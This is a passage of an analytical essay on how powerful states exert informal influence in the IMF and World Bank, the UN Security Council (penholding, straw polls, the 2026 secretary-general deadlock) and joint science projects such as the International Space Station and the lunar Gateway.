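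Most of this money came directly from the US government, which can give aid without other countries' agreement. It shows that Washington values Council votes, but not that it can pay for them through a body it shares with others. For aid from UN agencies, Kuziemko and Werker found an average rise of only 8%, too small and imprecise to distinguish from no rise. In the most newsworthy years the rise was 53%, a much clearer result. The extra UN money seems to have come mainly from the children's fund UNICEF, over which the United States has long had great influence. All five permanent members want votes on the Council, and the UNICEF result is one of the few findings from this test that point to the US in particular.

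Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland applied the same test to the World Bank and the IMF in two papers published in 2009. Their World Bank study covered 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that temporary Council members received more projects but not larger loans. *Trading Favors?* (2020) builds on the finding about projects. In the IMF study, Council members were more likely to be in a lending programme, and there was some evidence that they faced fewer conditions. In 2015 the three examined conditions more closely, using up to 314 IMF loans to 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, and found that Council members received about 30% fewer conditions than other borrowers.

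Copelovitch and Powers included Council seats in their models, which cover up to 159 countries between 1974 and 2014. They found no sign that a seat led to more or larger loans. In most of their models, a seat was associated with fewer conditions, by about nine points on a scale that gives more weight to stricter ones. They measured outcomes in the year after a country was on the Council, so they may have missed favours that arrived sooner. Still, the finding about conditions has held up better than the finding about access to loans.

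One reason may be that negotiating an IMF loan can take six months or more, which leaves little time to arrange a new programme for the sake of a particular vote. Leniency towards a country already negotiating or borrowing is easier to arrange.

### Conditions and enforcement

In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, Stone used the Fund's own records to study how many policy areas its loan conditions covered. He found that American influence reduced the number, but only for countries that were important to the United States and vulnerable enough to ask for its help. For other countries, the Fund's staff had wide discretion. This fits his theory that the leading state intervenes only when it cares a great deal.

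Influence can also appear after a loan begins, when a country misses its targets and the Fund decides whether to stop paying. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Stone (2004) examined monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. Countries with ties to influential states had their programmes suspended more often, but for shorter periods. A government that expects leniency has less reason to meet its targets, which would explain both results. Stone measured these ties partly by American aid and partly by membership of postcolonial institutions, so some of the influence he found probably belonged to former colonial powers. In a later book, he found that the Fund also waived more missed targets for countries important to US foreign policy.

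Investors seem to take this leniency into account. *Lobbying for Conditionality*, an unpublished paper by Park and Stone, describes a 2017 study by Terrence Chapman and colleagues that estimated how government bond interest rates changed after the IMF announced a loan. On average, IMF lending attracted private money, but lending to especially important countries, such as Russia and Argentina, drove it away. If investors expect the Fund to tolerate broken promises, its loans do less to reassure them. However, important borrowers also tend to be in larger and more frightening crises, which is difficult to adjust for completely.

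In *Pleasing the Principal* (2021), Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan found similar leniency at the World Bank. Borrowers that voted with the United States at the UN had to carry out fewer reforms, in fewer and less sensitive areas. But Clark and Dolan found no evidence that these countries traded favours for active American intervention. They suggest instead that the Bank's staff, perhaps unconsciously, design programmes they expect the United States to like.

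This form of control would take less effort than phone calls from the Treasury and be much harder to detect. IMF managers may similarly have dropped Ricardo Reis as chief economist because they expected the US to object. But staff who simply shared Washington's view of good policy might also ask less of governments that held the same view.

### The United States, or the five largest shareholders?

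Britain, France, Germany and Japan are also large shareholders, and they usually favor the same borrowers as the United States. In 2010, Mark Copelovitch calculated how closely each of the five countries' voting records matched those of IMF borrowers between 1983 and 2003. The correlations among the five sets of scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It is therefore hard to distinguish a borrower's closeness to the United States from its closeness to Japan or France.

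Copelovitch argues that how the IMF treats a borrower depends on whether the largest shareholders agree about it. In 1989, for instance, Britain and Germany opposed immediate approval of a 40% increase in Mexico's loan. The Fund postponed the increase, although the US government strongly supported it.

To test American influence more widely, Copelovitch and Powers replaced UN votes with two other measures of closeness to the United States, based on which treaties a country has joined and which international organisations it belongs to. Joining a treaty or an organisation takes more commitment than a vote in the General Assembly. The table gives their estimates of the effect of a country moving one standard deviation, a fairly typical amount, further from the United States.

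| Measure of distance from the US | Chance of a new IMF loan | Size of the loan | Conditions (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | 3.4 percentage points lower | No clear effect | 10 more |
| Treaties joined | 5.7 percentage points higher | About 60% larger | 10 more |
| Membership of international organisations | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Membership of organisations with enforcement powers | No clear effect | No clear effect | 26 more |

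On the treaty measure, countries politically further from the United States received more frequent and larger loans, the opposite of what we would expect if it steered money to its friends. Loan conditions fit that explanation better, since three of the four measures suggest that countries further from the US face more of them. Copelovitch and Powers also found that the average distance from all five large shareholders predicted outcomes about as well as distance from the United States alone.

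The paper's alternative measures have problems too. The United States stays out of many treaties that its closest allies have joined, so a country can score as similar to it just by joining few. Membership of treaties and organisations also changes slowly, which leaves less variation for a method that relies on changes within each country over time. The paper casts real doubt on the claim that countries close to the United States get more money, but it doesn't show that American influence is absent.

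Copelovitch and Powers think the Fund's records may understate American power in world finance. During the global financial crisis, for example, the US central bank offered dollars directly to Brazil, Mexico and Singapore. A country that gets help this way may never ask the IMF for a loan, so in the records it would look like a friend of the United States that the Fund did not favour. But unlike Stone, they argue that such outside options weaken the United States within the Fund, because other members want it to use its own money first.

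Park and Stone reply that the United States has access that the other four large shareholders lack, because its officials talk to the Fund's staff continually and see confidential information that other directors do not. They cite a 2021 study in which Trung Dang and Stone found that foreign purchases of local financial firms surged after IMF programmes required countries to open up their financial sectors. The buyers were overwhelmingly American rather than European or Japanese. This is some of the better evidence for a specifically American advantage, though American firms may also have been more willing to buy.

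### Banks, formulas and China

Private American interests also influence the Fund. Congress has to approve increases in the US quota, and Broz and Hawes, in *Congressional Politics of Financing the International Monetary Fund*, argue that legislators are more likely to vote for an increase if they receive more campaign money from banks that lend abroad. These banks have a lot to gain from IMF rescues. When the Fund announced a loan to Brazil in 1998, the shares of banks with large loans there rose in value by a total of $17.8 billion, according to an estimate cited by Park and Stone.

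Park and Stone compared the lobbying reports of large American financial firms with the conditions in IMF programmes a year later. When the firms lobbied more about banking, programmes contained more of the conditions that banks are thought to like, such as rules on debt and the opening of financial markets, but when the firms lobbied more overall, programmes contained fewer. Park and Stone suggest that banks normally want particular reforms, but in an emergency they want a rescue, and the rush to agree on one weakens the Fund's bargaining position.

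The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The study had only 67 observations and did not yet allow for the fact that countries choose whether to borrow. Some of the estimated effects also look too large to believe. Adding just over three banking lobbying reports, which is the average number, supposedly adds 85 labour-market conditions on the study's scale, more than one and a half times the average for a programme. Firms lobby about many things besides the IMF, so it would be surprising if a few reports had such a large effect.

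If Park and Stone are even roughly right, though, we need to be more careful in saying whether the United States controls the IMF. The Treasury may press the IMF for something because American banks lobbied for it, and ordinary American voters may gain little.

Smaller members have also used their positions to win favours. Kevin Morrison found in *Membership No Longer Has Its Privileges* (2013) that developing countries with a seat on the World Bank's Board used to receive extra money from its fund for the poorest countries. This advantage faded as the Bank reformed how it divided the money. His result gives some hope that clearer rules can limit informal power, though these reforms took an advantage from fairly weak members, and a leading state might have resisted them harder.

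China's rise could affect the pattern by giving borrowers another source of finance. Diego Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans when a country was also receiving Chinese aid. Competition for borrowers would explain this, although China may have chosen countries to which the Bank was already becoming more lenient. The finding does not show that China can obtain favours for friendly countries inside the Bank or the IMF.

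Most of the data in these studies end by 2014. In the period they cover, China had less money abroad and fewer IMF votes than it has now, and American governments seldom made demands of the two institutions as openly as Bessent has since 2025. American favouritism might have become stronger or weaker since that period.

### What one changed vote is worth

By Thacker's estimates, a country with average economic figures that agrees with the United States on five of ten key votes has a 9.9% chance of getting an IMF loan the next year if its voting record does not change. Its odds are the chance of getting a loan divided by the chance of not getting one, which is 0.099 ÷ 0.901, or 0.11.

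Now suppose the country switches one vote from opposing the United States to supporting it. Its score rises by 0.1, which multiplies the odds by about 1.31, to 0.144. Those odds equal a chance of 0.144 / 1.144, or 12.6%.

Among 1,000 such countries, about 126 would get loans instead of 99. The changed vote would therefore account for 27 of the loans, or roughly one in five, which is considerable favouritism. But even if the estimate were exactly right, nobody could tell from the data which 27 loans they were, because countries that borrow from the IMF nearly always have economic reasons to borrow.

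The data also don't show whether any other member objected to those 27 loans. The United States may have pushed some of them through against European resistance, while European directors may have wanted others just as much. Thacker's method would count both kinds the same way, because it records what the Fund approved, not what its members wanted beforehand. The average doesn't show how the influence was distributed either. The United States could have had a little influence over all 1,000 decisions, or complete control over 27 and none over the rest.

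## How do the permanent members run the Security Council beyond the veto?

Bargaining before a decision is easier to see at the UN Security Council than at the IMF, because diplomats talk about it and a few organisations record what they say. The veto lets the five permanent members block a resolution but not decide what it says. To control the wording, France, Britain and the United States rely largely on a custom that the UN Charter does not mention.

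Under a custom called penholding, a Council member, the penholder, drafts the resolutions on a given subject, such as Libya or Haiti. The penholder also leads the negotiations, calls emergency meetings, organises the Council's visits to the country and speaks first in meetings on the subject. According to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026), the three Western permanent members hold or share the pen on 34 of the Council's 45 active subjects. Of the 44 resolutions the report lists as adopted in 2025, these three members drafted 28 without a partner and nine more with one, while elected members working without any permanent member drafted four.

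### From first draft to vote

As the mandate of a UN peacekeeping mission nears its end, the penholder decides when to start work on renewing it. It writes an early text, sometimes called a "pre-zero draft", and discusses it with the other permanent members. If the mission is in Africa, it now usually consults the Council's three African members at this stage too. It then sounds out other elected members one by one and talks to the host government, the countries that supply the troops, and UN officials.

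The penholder emails a draft to all fifteen members only after this. Their diplomats go through it line by line, usually at the penholder's offices. The penholder then revises the text and sets a deadline. The text stands unless a member objects by then, in which case the penholder bargains with that member separately. The penholder then puts the final version "in blue", meaning it is ready for a vote, and the Council normally votes within 24 hours.

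The Council typically votes on a draft two to three weeks after it is first circulated to all members. By the time most elected members see a complete text, the permanent members may already have agreed on much of it. A member that wants changes must also consider what would happen if the mandate ran out. Security Council Report found that penholders sometimes see a long negotiation as a tactical disadvantage, because it gives others time to raise difficult issues. Members can allow more time for negotiation by extending a mandate briefly, as they did in March 2026 when they renewed the UN mission in Afghanistan for only three months.

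The penholder can also set aside the UN's own analysis for political reasons, or decide not to draft anything. Sievers and Daws (2023) point out in *Backgrounder on the “penholder” practice for drafting outcome documents (with Table)* that if a penholder chooses not to address a new development, the Council may not respond to it at all.

A February 2025 resolution on Ukraine shows how much wording can matter. The United States alone drafted the text, which called for a swift end to the war but did not mention Russia's full-scale invasion or reaffirm Ukraine's territorial integrity. The omissions dismayed the Council's five European members other than Russia. Two of them, France and Britain, could have vetoed the resolution, but that would have meant blocking a call for peace and defying their main ally. All five abstained, and the resolution passed with the other ten votes.

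A penholder still needs nine votes, and often the cooperation of the country concerned. Britain, the penholder on Somalia, explored a resolution on what should replace the UN mission there. Somalia, then an elected member of the Council, was uncomfortable with the idea, and Britain could not get the resolution.

### How three members came to hold the pen

In the early 1990s the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly, generally ran negotiations with all the members present. France, Britain and the United States often raced to produce the first draft, because its author would then chair the experts' talks. In 2001, for example, Britain and France both drafted plans for revising the UN programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food, and the British draft became the only one discussed. Around 2003 each of the three began to keep its own subjects from year to year, which Sievers and Daws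 say was mainly a way to stop competing.

Penholding began as a way to save effort, much as Keohane's theory of transaction costs would predict. But France, Britain and the United States divided the work among themselves. France and Britain tend to hold the pen on their former colonies, and the United States on subjects that matter to its foreign policy. SCProcedure's *2026 Security Council Penholders / Lead Countries* (2026) describes most penholders as "self-designated". Britain, for example, named itself penholder on Yemen when the country came before the Council in 2011.

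No written rule protects these claims. Any member may submit a draft, and the Council's rules of procedure provide for several drafts on the same subject. The penholders' power therefore depends on whether the other members are willing to defer to them.

Elected members defer partly because they have less experience. The three say they have the staff and institutional memory to do the work, while elected members leave after two years and take much of their knowledge with them. This advantage is real, but it comes partly from the system itself, since diplomats learn a subject by drafting resolutions on it. Some small African delegations don't want the pen because they lack the staff. Others prefer to advise the penholder privately, which lets them push their own priorities without brokering a compromise.

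China and Russia have long complained about the arrangement, but they seem happy to lead the drafting on some subjects. Russia shares that role with the United States on the UN force in the Golan Heights. For more than a decade elected members drafted the resolutions on Afghanistan, until China sought the role in 2025. The United States resisted and backed South Korea, and the two sides circulated rival drafts. The United States then gave way, perhaps partly because China had decided not to block a resolution authorising a force against gangs in Haiti. If so, two permanent members decided between them who would lead on a subject that elected members used to handle.

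### What the five can settle in private

When sponsors consult the permanent members first, those members can have a passage removed before most elected members have seen it. A threat to veto can achieve this without appearing in the voting record. The effect of such threats is hard to measure from outside, because sponsors drop drafts for several reasons. In 2003, for instance, the sponsors of a draft on Iraq withdrew it under threat of a veto, but they may also have lacked the nine votes needed to pass it.

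The threat of a veto does not always keep a draft from a vote, because a sponsor that expects to lose may still want its opponent to suffer politically for voting no in public. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a draft on Sudan, and the British representative called the veto "mean, nasty and cynical".

The permanent members also have a say in which jobs the elected members get. Elected members traditionally chair the committees that oversee UN sanctions. They agree on a list of chairs among themselves and send it to the permanent members for approval. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the elected members submitted their list for 2026 by October 2025, and the five replied only in late December. The United States apparently opposed Colombia's bid to chair the committee on Haiti, while Donald Trump was quarrelling with Colombia's president, and Colombia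 gave up the post.

A harder dispute followed over whether to appoint a chair for the Iran committee. France, Germany and Britain had triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, but China and Russia insist that those sanctions no longer exist. They rejected any list of committee chairs that included one for Iran, while the Western members refused to leave it out. Members treat the list as a package, so no other committee could get a chair. At the start of July 2026, the Council had gone longer without chairs than at any time since it began recording their appointment in 1979. The Council's presidents did the committees' urgent work, but the working group on children in armed conflict had seven unfinished country reports from the previous year.

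In March 2026 China and Russia opposed a briefing on the Iran committee and lost by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions. They could not veto the briefing because the question was procedural. They had more power over the choice of committee chairs, which members settle by consensus. This informal custom let the two permanent members block a decision that they could not have blocked under the voting rule.

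### Who gets the senior posts

By custom, certain senior jobs on the UN's staff also go to nationals of the permanent members. The secretary-general appoints the heads of departments, and the Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. In 1992 the General Assembly said that no state's nationals should monopolize senior posts or succeed one another in them. Yet French nationals ran UN peacekeeping without a break from 1997 through 2025. From 2007 through 2025, Britons ran humanitarian affairs, Americans ran political affairs, and Chinese nationals ran economic and social affairs. Russians led the counter-terrorism office from its creation in 2017.

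A government probably finds it easier to learn what a department is planning when one of its former diplomats runs it. This is useful to penholders, who rely on these departments for information about conflicts. But such access does not prove that the department head takes orders from that government, and one who openly served it would quickly lose the trust of the others. The custom resembles the American claim to the second post at the IMF, except that five rivals divide the UN posts among themselves.

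The five permanent members can ask for these posts when the UN chooses a secretary-general. Any of them can block a candidate, so candidates have good reason to promise each of them something.

### How straw polls work

Under Article 97 of the Charter, the General Assembly appoints the secretary-general "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". The recommendation needs nine votes and no veto, so a permanent member that blocks a candidate is using formal power.

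The rest of the procedure for choosing the Secretary-General is mostly custom, and some of it gives the Council more power over the choice. The Charter does not limit the Council to recommending one candidate, but in 1946 the General Assembly said that it "would be desirable" to receive only one. The Council has never recommended more, so the Assembly normally has no other candidate to choose.

Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026) traces another custom, straw polls on candidates for Secretary-General, to 1981. China vetoed a third term for Kurt Waldheim of Austria, and the United States vetoed the candidate China supported, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. After 16 failed ballots, the Council's president, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, persuaded both men to step aside. He gave the permanent members blue papers listing nine new candidates and asked which they would discourage.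 He then gave all fifteen members white papers and asked which they would encourage. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru proved acceptable, and the Council recommended him.

Otunnu's method developed into the modern straw poll, an informal secret ballot that tests support before any binding vote. Each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In the early rounds all the ballots look the same, so nobody can tell whether an objection comes from a permanent member. Later the permanent members get ballots of a different colour, which show how many of them object but not which ones. Members negotiate over when to introduce the coloured ballots, according to The Global Observatory's *The Votes That Make a Secretary-General* (2026).

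The Council keeps no official record of a straw poll and destroys the ballots, though the results usually leak. This secrecy makes it easier for a permanent member to block someone. A formal veto brings the bad publicity that Stone thinks restrains leading states, while a coloured ballot hides which of the five said no. Some elected members also wanted secrecy, and were among the several members that refused when Denmark, Greece and Latvia wanted to publish the results of the 2026 polls.

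Straw polls also have practical benefits for everyone. They helped end the 1981 deadlock after 16 formal ballots had failed to do so, and they let candidates withdraw without a public defeat.

### The deadlock of 2026

António Guterres's second term as secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026. The first straw poll to choose his successor, on 30 July, had seven candidates. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, came first with ten votes of encouragement. The members first used coloured ballots in the sixth poll, on 16 October, and no candidate had the support of all five permanent members. KSAT reported that each of the three leading candidates had two permanent members against them. Otunnu, who invented the method, was now a candidate, and ten members voted to discourage him.

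The tenth poll, on 30 November, produced these results for the leading candidates:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 or 7 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The figures come from *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, an Associated Press report published by Business Standard. Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor* gives the higher count against Rodrigues-Birkett. Four other candidates were well behind, and each also faced opposition from at least one permanent member.

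Only Grynspan had the nine votes needed for a recommendation. None of the 15 members abstained on her, so eight of the ten elected members and three of the five permanent members encouraged her. Without the veto, she would have been well placed to win. The other three candidates fell short of nine votes, so each would have needed more support even if every permanent member had dropped its objections.

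Nobody outside the Council knows for certain who objected. UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, names the United States and Russia as the presumed opponents of Grynspan. According to Infokava, a diplomat told The National that Britain was probably the only permanent member against Nusseibeh. Human rights groups have criticised her because her government is accused of arming a militia in Sudan, which it denies.

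A discouraging vote is not a veto, and the permanent member that casts it may later drop its opposition. Between the ninth and tenth polls, ten days apart, the number of permanent members against Nusseibeh fell from three to one. China even vetoed Waldheim in 1971 and 1976 before abstaining each time and letting him through. A permanent member can therefore discourage a candidate it would eventually accept, hoping to get a better one or a promise first.

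By 4 December 2026 the Council had still not chosen a successor to Guterres. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that all fifteen members wanted a decision before the end of the year but that they might need a caretaker. The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) reported that officials were also considering extending Guterres's term. If the deadlock lasts into January, new members will have replaced five of the ten elected ones and will take part in the choice.

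The Assembly has got around a deadlock in the Council before. In 1950 the Soviet Union refused to accept a second term for Trygve Lie, the first secretary-general, and the Assembly extended his term by three years without a recommendation from the Council. The vote was 46 to 5, with 8 abstentions. But three permanent members, the United States, Britain and France, were among the sponsors. The Assembly would find it much harder to appoint someone whom both Washington and Moscow opposed.

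The deadlock also shows that the veto does little to help a permanent member get the person it wants. Elected members have had less say over the result than their eight votes for Grynspan suggest, but we can't attribute that to one dominant state.

### What elected members have achieved

Elected members have sometimes acted where the permanent members could not agree. During the Syrian civil war, Australia, Luxembourg and later Jordan proposed separating humanitarian aid from the political dispute. In 2014 they drafted resolution 2139, which demanded access for aid. Another resolution that year allowed UN convoys to enter Syria from neighbouring countries without the Syrian government's consent. Elected members kept drafting renewals, and the arrangement lasted about nine years despite the government's objections. Russia, the government's ally, used its veto to reduce the number of crossings,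 then ended the authorisation in 2023 by vetoing a renewal.

Gaza is a stricter test, because the United States had vetoed earlier calls for a ceasefire. On 25 March 2024 the Council adopted resolution 2728, which demanded a ceasefire for the month of Ramadan. It was the first resolution that all ten elected members had drafted together. Fourteen members voted for it and the United States abstained. The elected members had therefore secured a resolution that the United States did not support, although it had no noticeable effect on the fighting.

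In March 2024 the Security Council adopted a resolution on Gaza drafted by its ten elected members. They drafted three more in 2024 and 2025, and each won 14 votes, but the United States vetoed them. All four drafts had enough votes to pass, so the first succeeded only because the United States chose to abstain. The Council did adopt a resolution on Gaza in November 2025, which the United States had written.

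Elected members have had steadier influence on African subjects. The three African members increasingly act as a bloc, and Security Council Report calls their support a "de facto requirement" for anything the Council adopts about the continent. African governments have also become more willing to challenge a penholder. Mali formally rejected France as its penholder in March 2023, after turning to Russia for military help. France and Britain have more reason to consult widely when African governments can look to Russia or China for support.

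This helps explain why the three have shared more pens since 2022. A partner from the region can bring useful knowledge and votes. In 2024 Britain worked with Mozambique on a statement about Central Africa. Members had failed to agree on one since 2019, mainly because of disputes over climate change, but Mozambique reportedly helped win Russia over. However, the established penholders decide when to share and with whom, and they often choose members who already agree with them. In some partnerships the permanent member does most of the work and the elected member's role is largely symbolic.

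### Have reforms changed practice?

The Council records its working methods in presidential notes, which all fifteen members must accept. In a 2014 note, it confirmed that any member may be a penholder. In a December 2023 note, it asked penholders to consult all members early, allow enough time and make better use of elected members' expertise. A year later, the Council added the 2023 note's contents to its main compendium of working methods.

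Practice has changed a little, but the notes probably explain only part of the change. Germany began to share the pen with Britain on Libya sanctions and Sudan in 2019, and sharing became more common after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, before the 2023 note. Some arrangements lasted no later than the end of the year, including Mexico's with Britain on Colombia in 2022 and Sierra Leone's with France on Congo in 2024. Elected members have asked since 2018 for the chairs of sanctions committees to share the pen on the subjects their committees cover, but only three chairs have done so.

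Council members have also promised to try to agree on committee chairs by 1 October each year, but they have never met that date. In 2023 they adopted a fallback under which the Council's president would do the chairs' work during January if they had not agreed. They needed this fallback until the end of May in 2025 and for even longer in 2026. Some members think there would be less pressure to settle the dispute if the committees worked normally in the meantime.

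Efforts to open up the choice of secretary-general have achieved more. Since 2016, candidates have answered questions in public before the General Assembly. But Security Council Report's *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026) explains that when governments negotiated the rules for 2026, the permanent members generally opposed compulsory hearings and a deadline for nominations. Otunnu entered the race six days before the first poll, and the Council included him although the Assembly had not yet heard him. The campaign group 1 for 8 Billion reports in *UN Security Council conducts first straw poll* (2026) that most UN members supported letting the Assembly hold its own straw poll, but the final resolution left the idea out. Such a poll would have shown publicly whom the wider membership preferred, making a veto of that person more embarrassing, though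 still possible.

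## Who decides in the International Space Station, ITER and CERN?

Members of a joint science project share control of something they build, rather than of money, as in the IMF, or resolutions, as in the Security Council. One member can therefore gain power by owning a part that the others need, whatever the voting rules are.

The International Space Station, ITER and CERN range from a project with one lead partner to one with none. The United States leads the Space Station, which has been in orbit since 1998. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France. The EU takes part through the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which is the largest contributor. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member states with one vote each. Some people who want an international AI laboratory call the idea a "CERN for AI".

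| | Space Station | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payer | United States, with 76.6% of the operating costs shared outside the Russian part | Euratom, with about 45% of construction costs | Germany, with about a fifth of members' contributions |
| If members cannot agree | NASA decides most technical matters | Weighted vote on some matters, unanimity on others | Majority or two-thirds vote, one vote per state |
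| Owner of the hardware | Each partner owns what it supplied | The ITER Organization | CERN |
| Daily direction | Control centres in Houston and Moscow | A Director-General, with national agencies supplying most parts | A Director-General |

### NASA's lead role on the Space Station

The Station's partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states acting as one partner through the European Space Agency (ESA). Their 1998 agreement, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), calls the project a "genuine partnership" under "the lead role of the United States". NASA, the US space agency, is responsible for overall management, engineering and safety rules. A partner needs an agreement with the United States before it can add to the Station.

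NASA has a separate memorandum with each of the other four agencies setting out the details, so it is a party to all four, while each of the others is a party to only one. Under NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), a board of all five agencies should make decisions about running the Station by consensus. If the board cannot agree in the time available, its chair, who always comes from NASA, can decide.

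The memorandum limits this power in two ways. A partner can refuse to apply a decision to its own modules while the dispute continues, and the chair cannot settle questions that are mainly political. Those questions go to consultations between the agencies or governments, and to arbitration only if the governments concerned accept it. NASA can therefore break a deadlock over the Station's common systems, but it cannot make Europe run the European laboratory in a way Europe opposes. But in an emergency, if there is no time to consult, NASA can take the decisions needed to protect the crew.

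### Paying in services

A partner earns the right to use the Station by supplying parts of it. Europe and Japan each built a laboratory but kept only 51% of its experiment space. NASA got 46.7% and Canada 2.3%, because they supply the power, robotic arm and other services that the laboratories depend on. NASA kept 97.7% of the space in its own laboratory, and Russia kept everything in its part of the Station.

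The four partners other than Russia also divide the electricity and crew time available for research. NASA gets 76.6%, Japan 12.8%, Europe 8.3% and Canada 2.3%, and each pays the same percentage of their common operating costs. The partners try not to exchange cash, so Europe can pay its share by carrying cargo or doing other work. It sent five robotic cargo ships to the Station between 2008 and 2014.

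Barter lets a partner spend its space budget on its own industry instead of paying NASA. But NASA has to agree on which services it will accept in exchange, and if NASA changes its plans, a partner may find it hard to find another use for something it built for NASA.

### How the United States changed the plan

The United States, Europe, Japan and Canada signed an earlier agreement in 1988 for a station named Freedom. In early 1993 President Clinton ordered NASA to redesign it to save money, although the partners were already developing their own parts. That June the project survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote. In September Vice President Al Gore and Russia's prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed to plan a joint station.

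The United States, Europe, Japan and Canada did not formally invite Russia to become a partner until 6 December. The other three could have refused to sign the invitation, but the Station might then have lost its remaining support in Congress, and they could not have built one without the United States. They also had reasons to welcome Russia. The 1998 agreement says that Russia's long experience with the Mir station would benefit everyone. The redesign is good evidence that the United States could change the project before asking its partners for approval, but weaker evidence that it forced them to accept something they opposed.

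A later cut hurt the partners more clearly. In the 1998 memorandum NASA promised living quarters and a rescue vehicle that would allow a crew of seven, with four places for partners other than Russia. Europe's 8.3% share of those four would have been a third of a place, or one six-month stay every 18 months. In 2001 the Bush administration dropped both the quarters and the vehicle because the Station was far over budget. The crew stayed at three or fewer until 2009, which left little time for research and few seats for Europeans, Japanese and Canadians.

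The partners complained, but they had little legal basis for forcing NASA to deliver. The agreement makes each government's financial obligations depend on the money its legislature provides. This clause applies equally to every partner, but in practice it gives the United States the most freedom, because the others lose far more when the US Congress cuts funding than the United States loses when Canada's parliament does.

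### Keeping China out

The United States was able to keep China off the Station because admitting a new partner requires the consent of every existing one. Even letting an outsider use a laboratory requires consensus. In 2010 ESA's head, Jean-Jacques Dordain, said he wanted to invite China, India and South Korea to join. The following year Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without specific permission, which made American consent very unlikely.

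Japan or Russia could also have blocked China, so the United States was using a formal power under the partnership's rules. This shows that the United States could stop the partnership from growing, but not that it could control what its partners did elsewhere. European astronauts trained with Chinese ones in 2017. But in 2023 ESA's head, Josef Aschbacher, said that the agency had neither the money nor the political approval to send astronauts to China's own station, which China had finished the year before. European governments had an alternative to the American-led project but were not willing to use it.

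### What the partners' ownership was worth

Each partner in the International Space Station owns the modules it supplied, keeps legal control over them and decides whether a proposed use of them is peaceful. Europe could therefore keep American military research out of its laboratory, even though NASA has the right to use nearly half of it.

Russia had more power than the other partners because it owned the engines the Station needed to stay in orbit and the spacecraft it needed to carry crews. In 2001 Russia sold a seat to Dennis Tito, an American businessman. NASA and the other partners objected, and NASA refused to train him in Houston. His Russian crewmates then refused to train without him. The partners gave way a few days before the launch, and Tito spent about a week on board.

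Russia's position became stronger when NASA retired the Space Shuttle in July 2011. From then until SpaceX, an American company, carried its first crew in May 2020, only Russia could take people to the Station. By then, the price NASA paid for a seat had risen from a little over $20 million to more than $80 million. A US law restricted payments to Russia's space agency because of Russian help for Iran's weapons programmes, and Congress had to make exceptions to it. NASA went on buying seats even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and the United States imposed sanctions.

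But Russia did not take over the Station's management. It never launched the large solar power platform listed in the 1998 memorandum, so it needed American electricity as well as American money. It did use its position to raise prices and to do as it liked with its own seats.

The founders seem to have seen the danger of depending on a part that another partner owned. If Canada leaves, the 1998 agreement requires it to ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian robotic arm, and to hand over drawings, software and spare parts. The United States must pay compensation if it takes over the equipment. No such clause covers Russia, probably because Russia would never have signed one. A treaty can therefore limit the leverage of a partner that owns a critical part, but the partners with the most leverage can most easily refuse such terms.

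### The lunar Gateway

NASA planned the Gateway, a small station orbiting the Moon, with ESA, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Europe was to supply living quarters and a module for refuelling and communications. In exchange, ESA would get three astronaut flights, which it expected to give to a German, a French and an Italian astronaut, in that order.

In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed cancelling the Gateway, but in July Congress provided $2.6 billion to continue it. In March 2026 NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said the agency would "pause Gateway in its current form" and build a base on the Moon's surface instead. He added that NASA would "leverage international partner commitments" for the new plan, according to *NASA to Pause Orbital Lunar Station Project*, an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle.

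Aschbacher attended the event in Washington where NASA announced the change. The announcement surprised the European participants, according to MeteoWeb's *Luna, l'ESA avvia consultazioni dopo lo stop della NASA alla stazione Gateway* (2026), which also reports that ESA said the same day that it was consulting its member states, partners and industry about the implications. ESA would presumably have worked these out earlier if it had helped make the decision, though NASA may well have warned it in advance.

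About a week later, Aschbacher told AFP that he would have to negotiate with Isaacman over whether Europe could use its three seats for flights to the lunar surface. The Standard's *Europe to negotiate with NASA on lunar missions* quotes him asking what "countervalue" Europe would need to bring. Europe had already built some of the hardware it was supposed to provide in exchange for those seats.

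By June NASA had told the American company Northrop Grumman to stop work on its Gateway module, and it planned to reuse the power unit in a nuclear propulsion test, according to hashmag.gr's *Η NASA ζήτησε από τη Northrop Grumman να σταματήσει την εργασία*. ESA decided to keep building its own modules (Lenta.ru's *Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway* (2026)). In September Isaacman warned that Europe's place in the American lunar programme was no longer guaranteed. He did not want symbolic partners in the race with China, Rochefort reported in *La douche froide* (2026).

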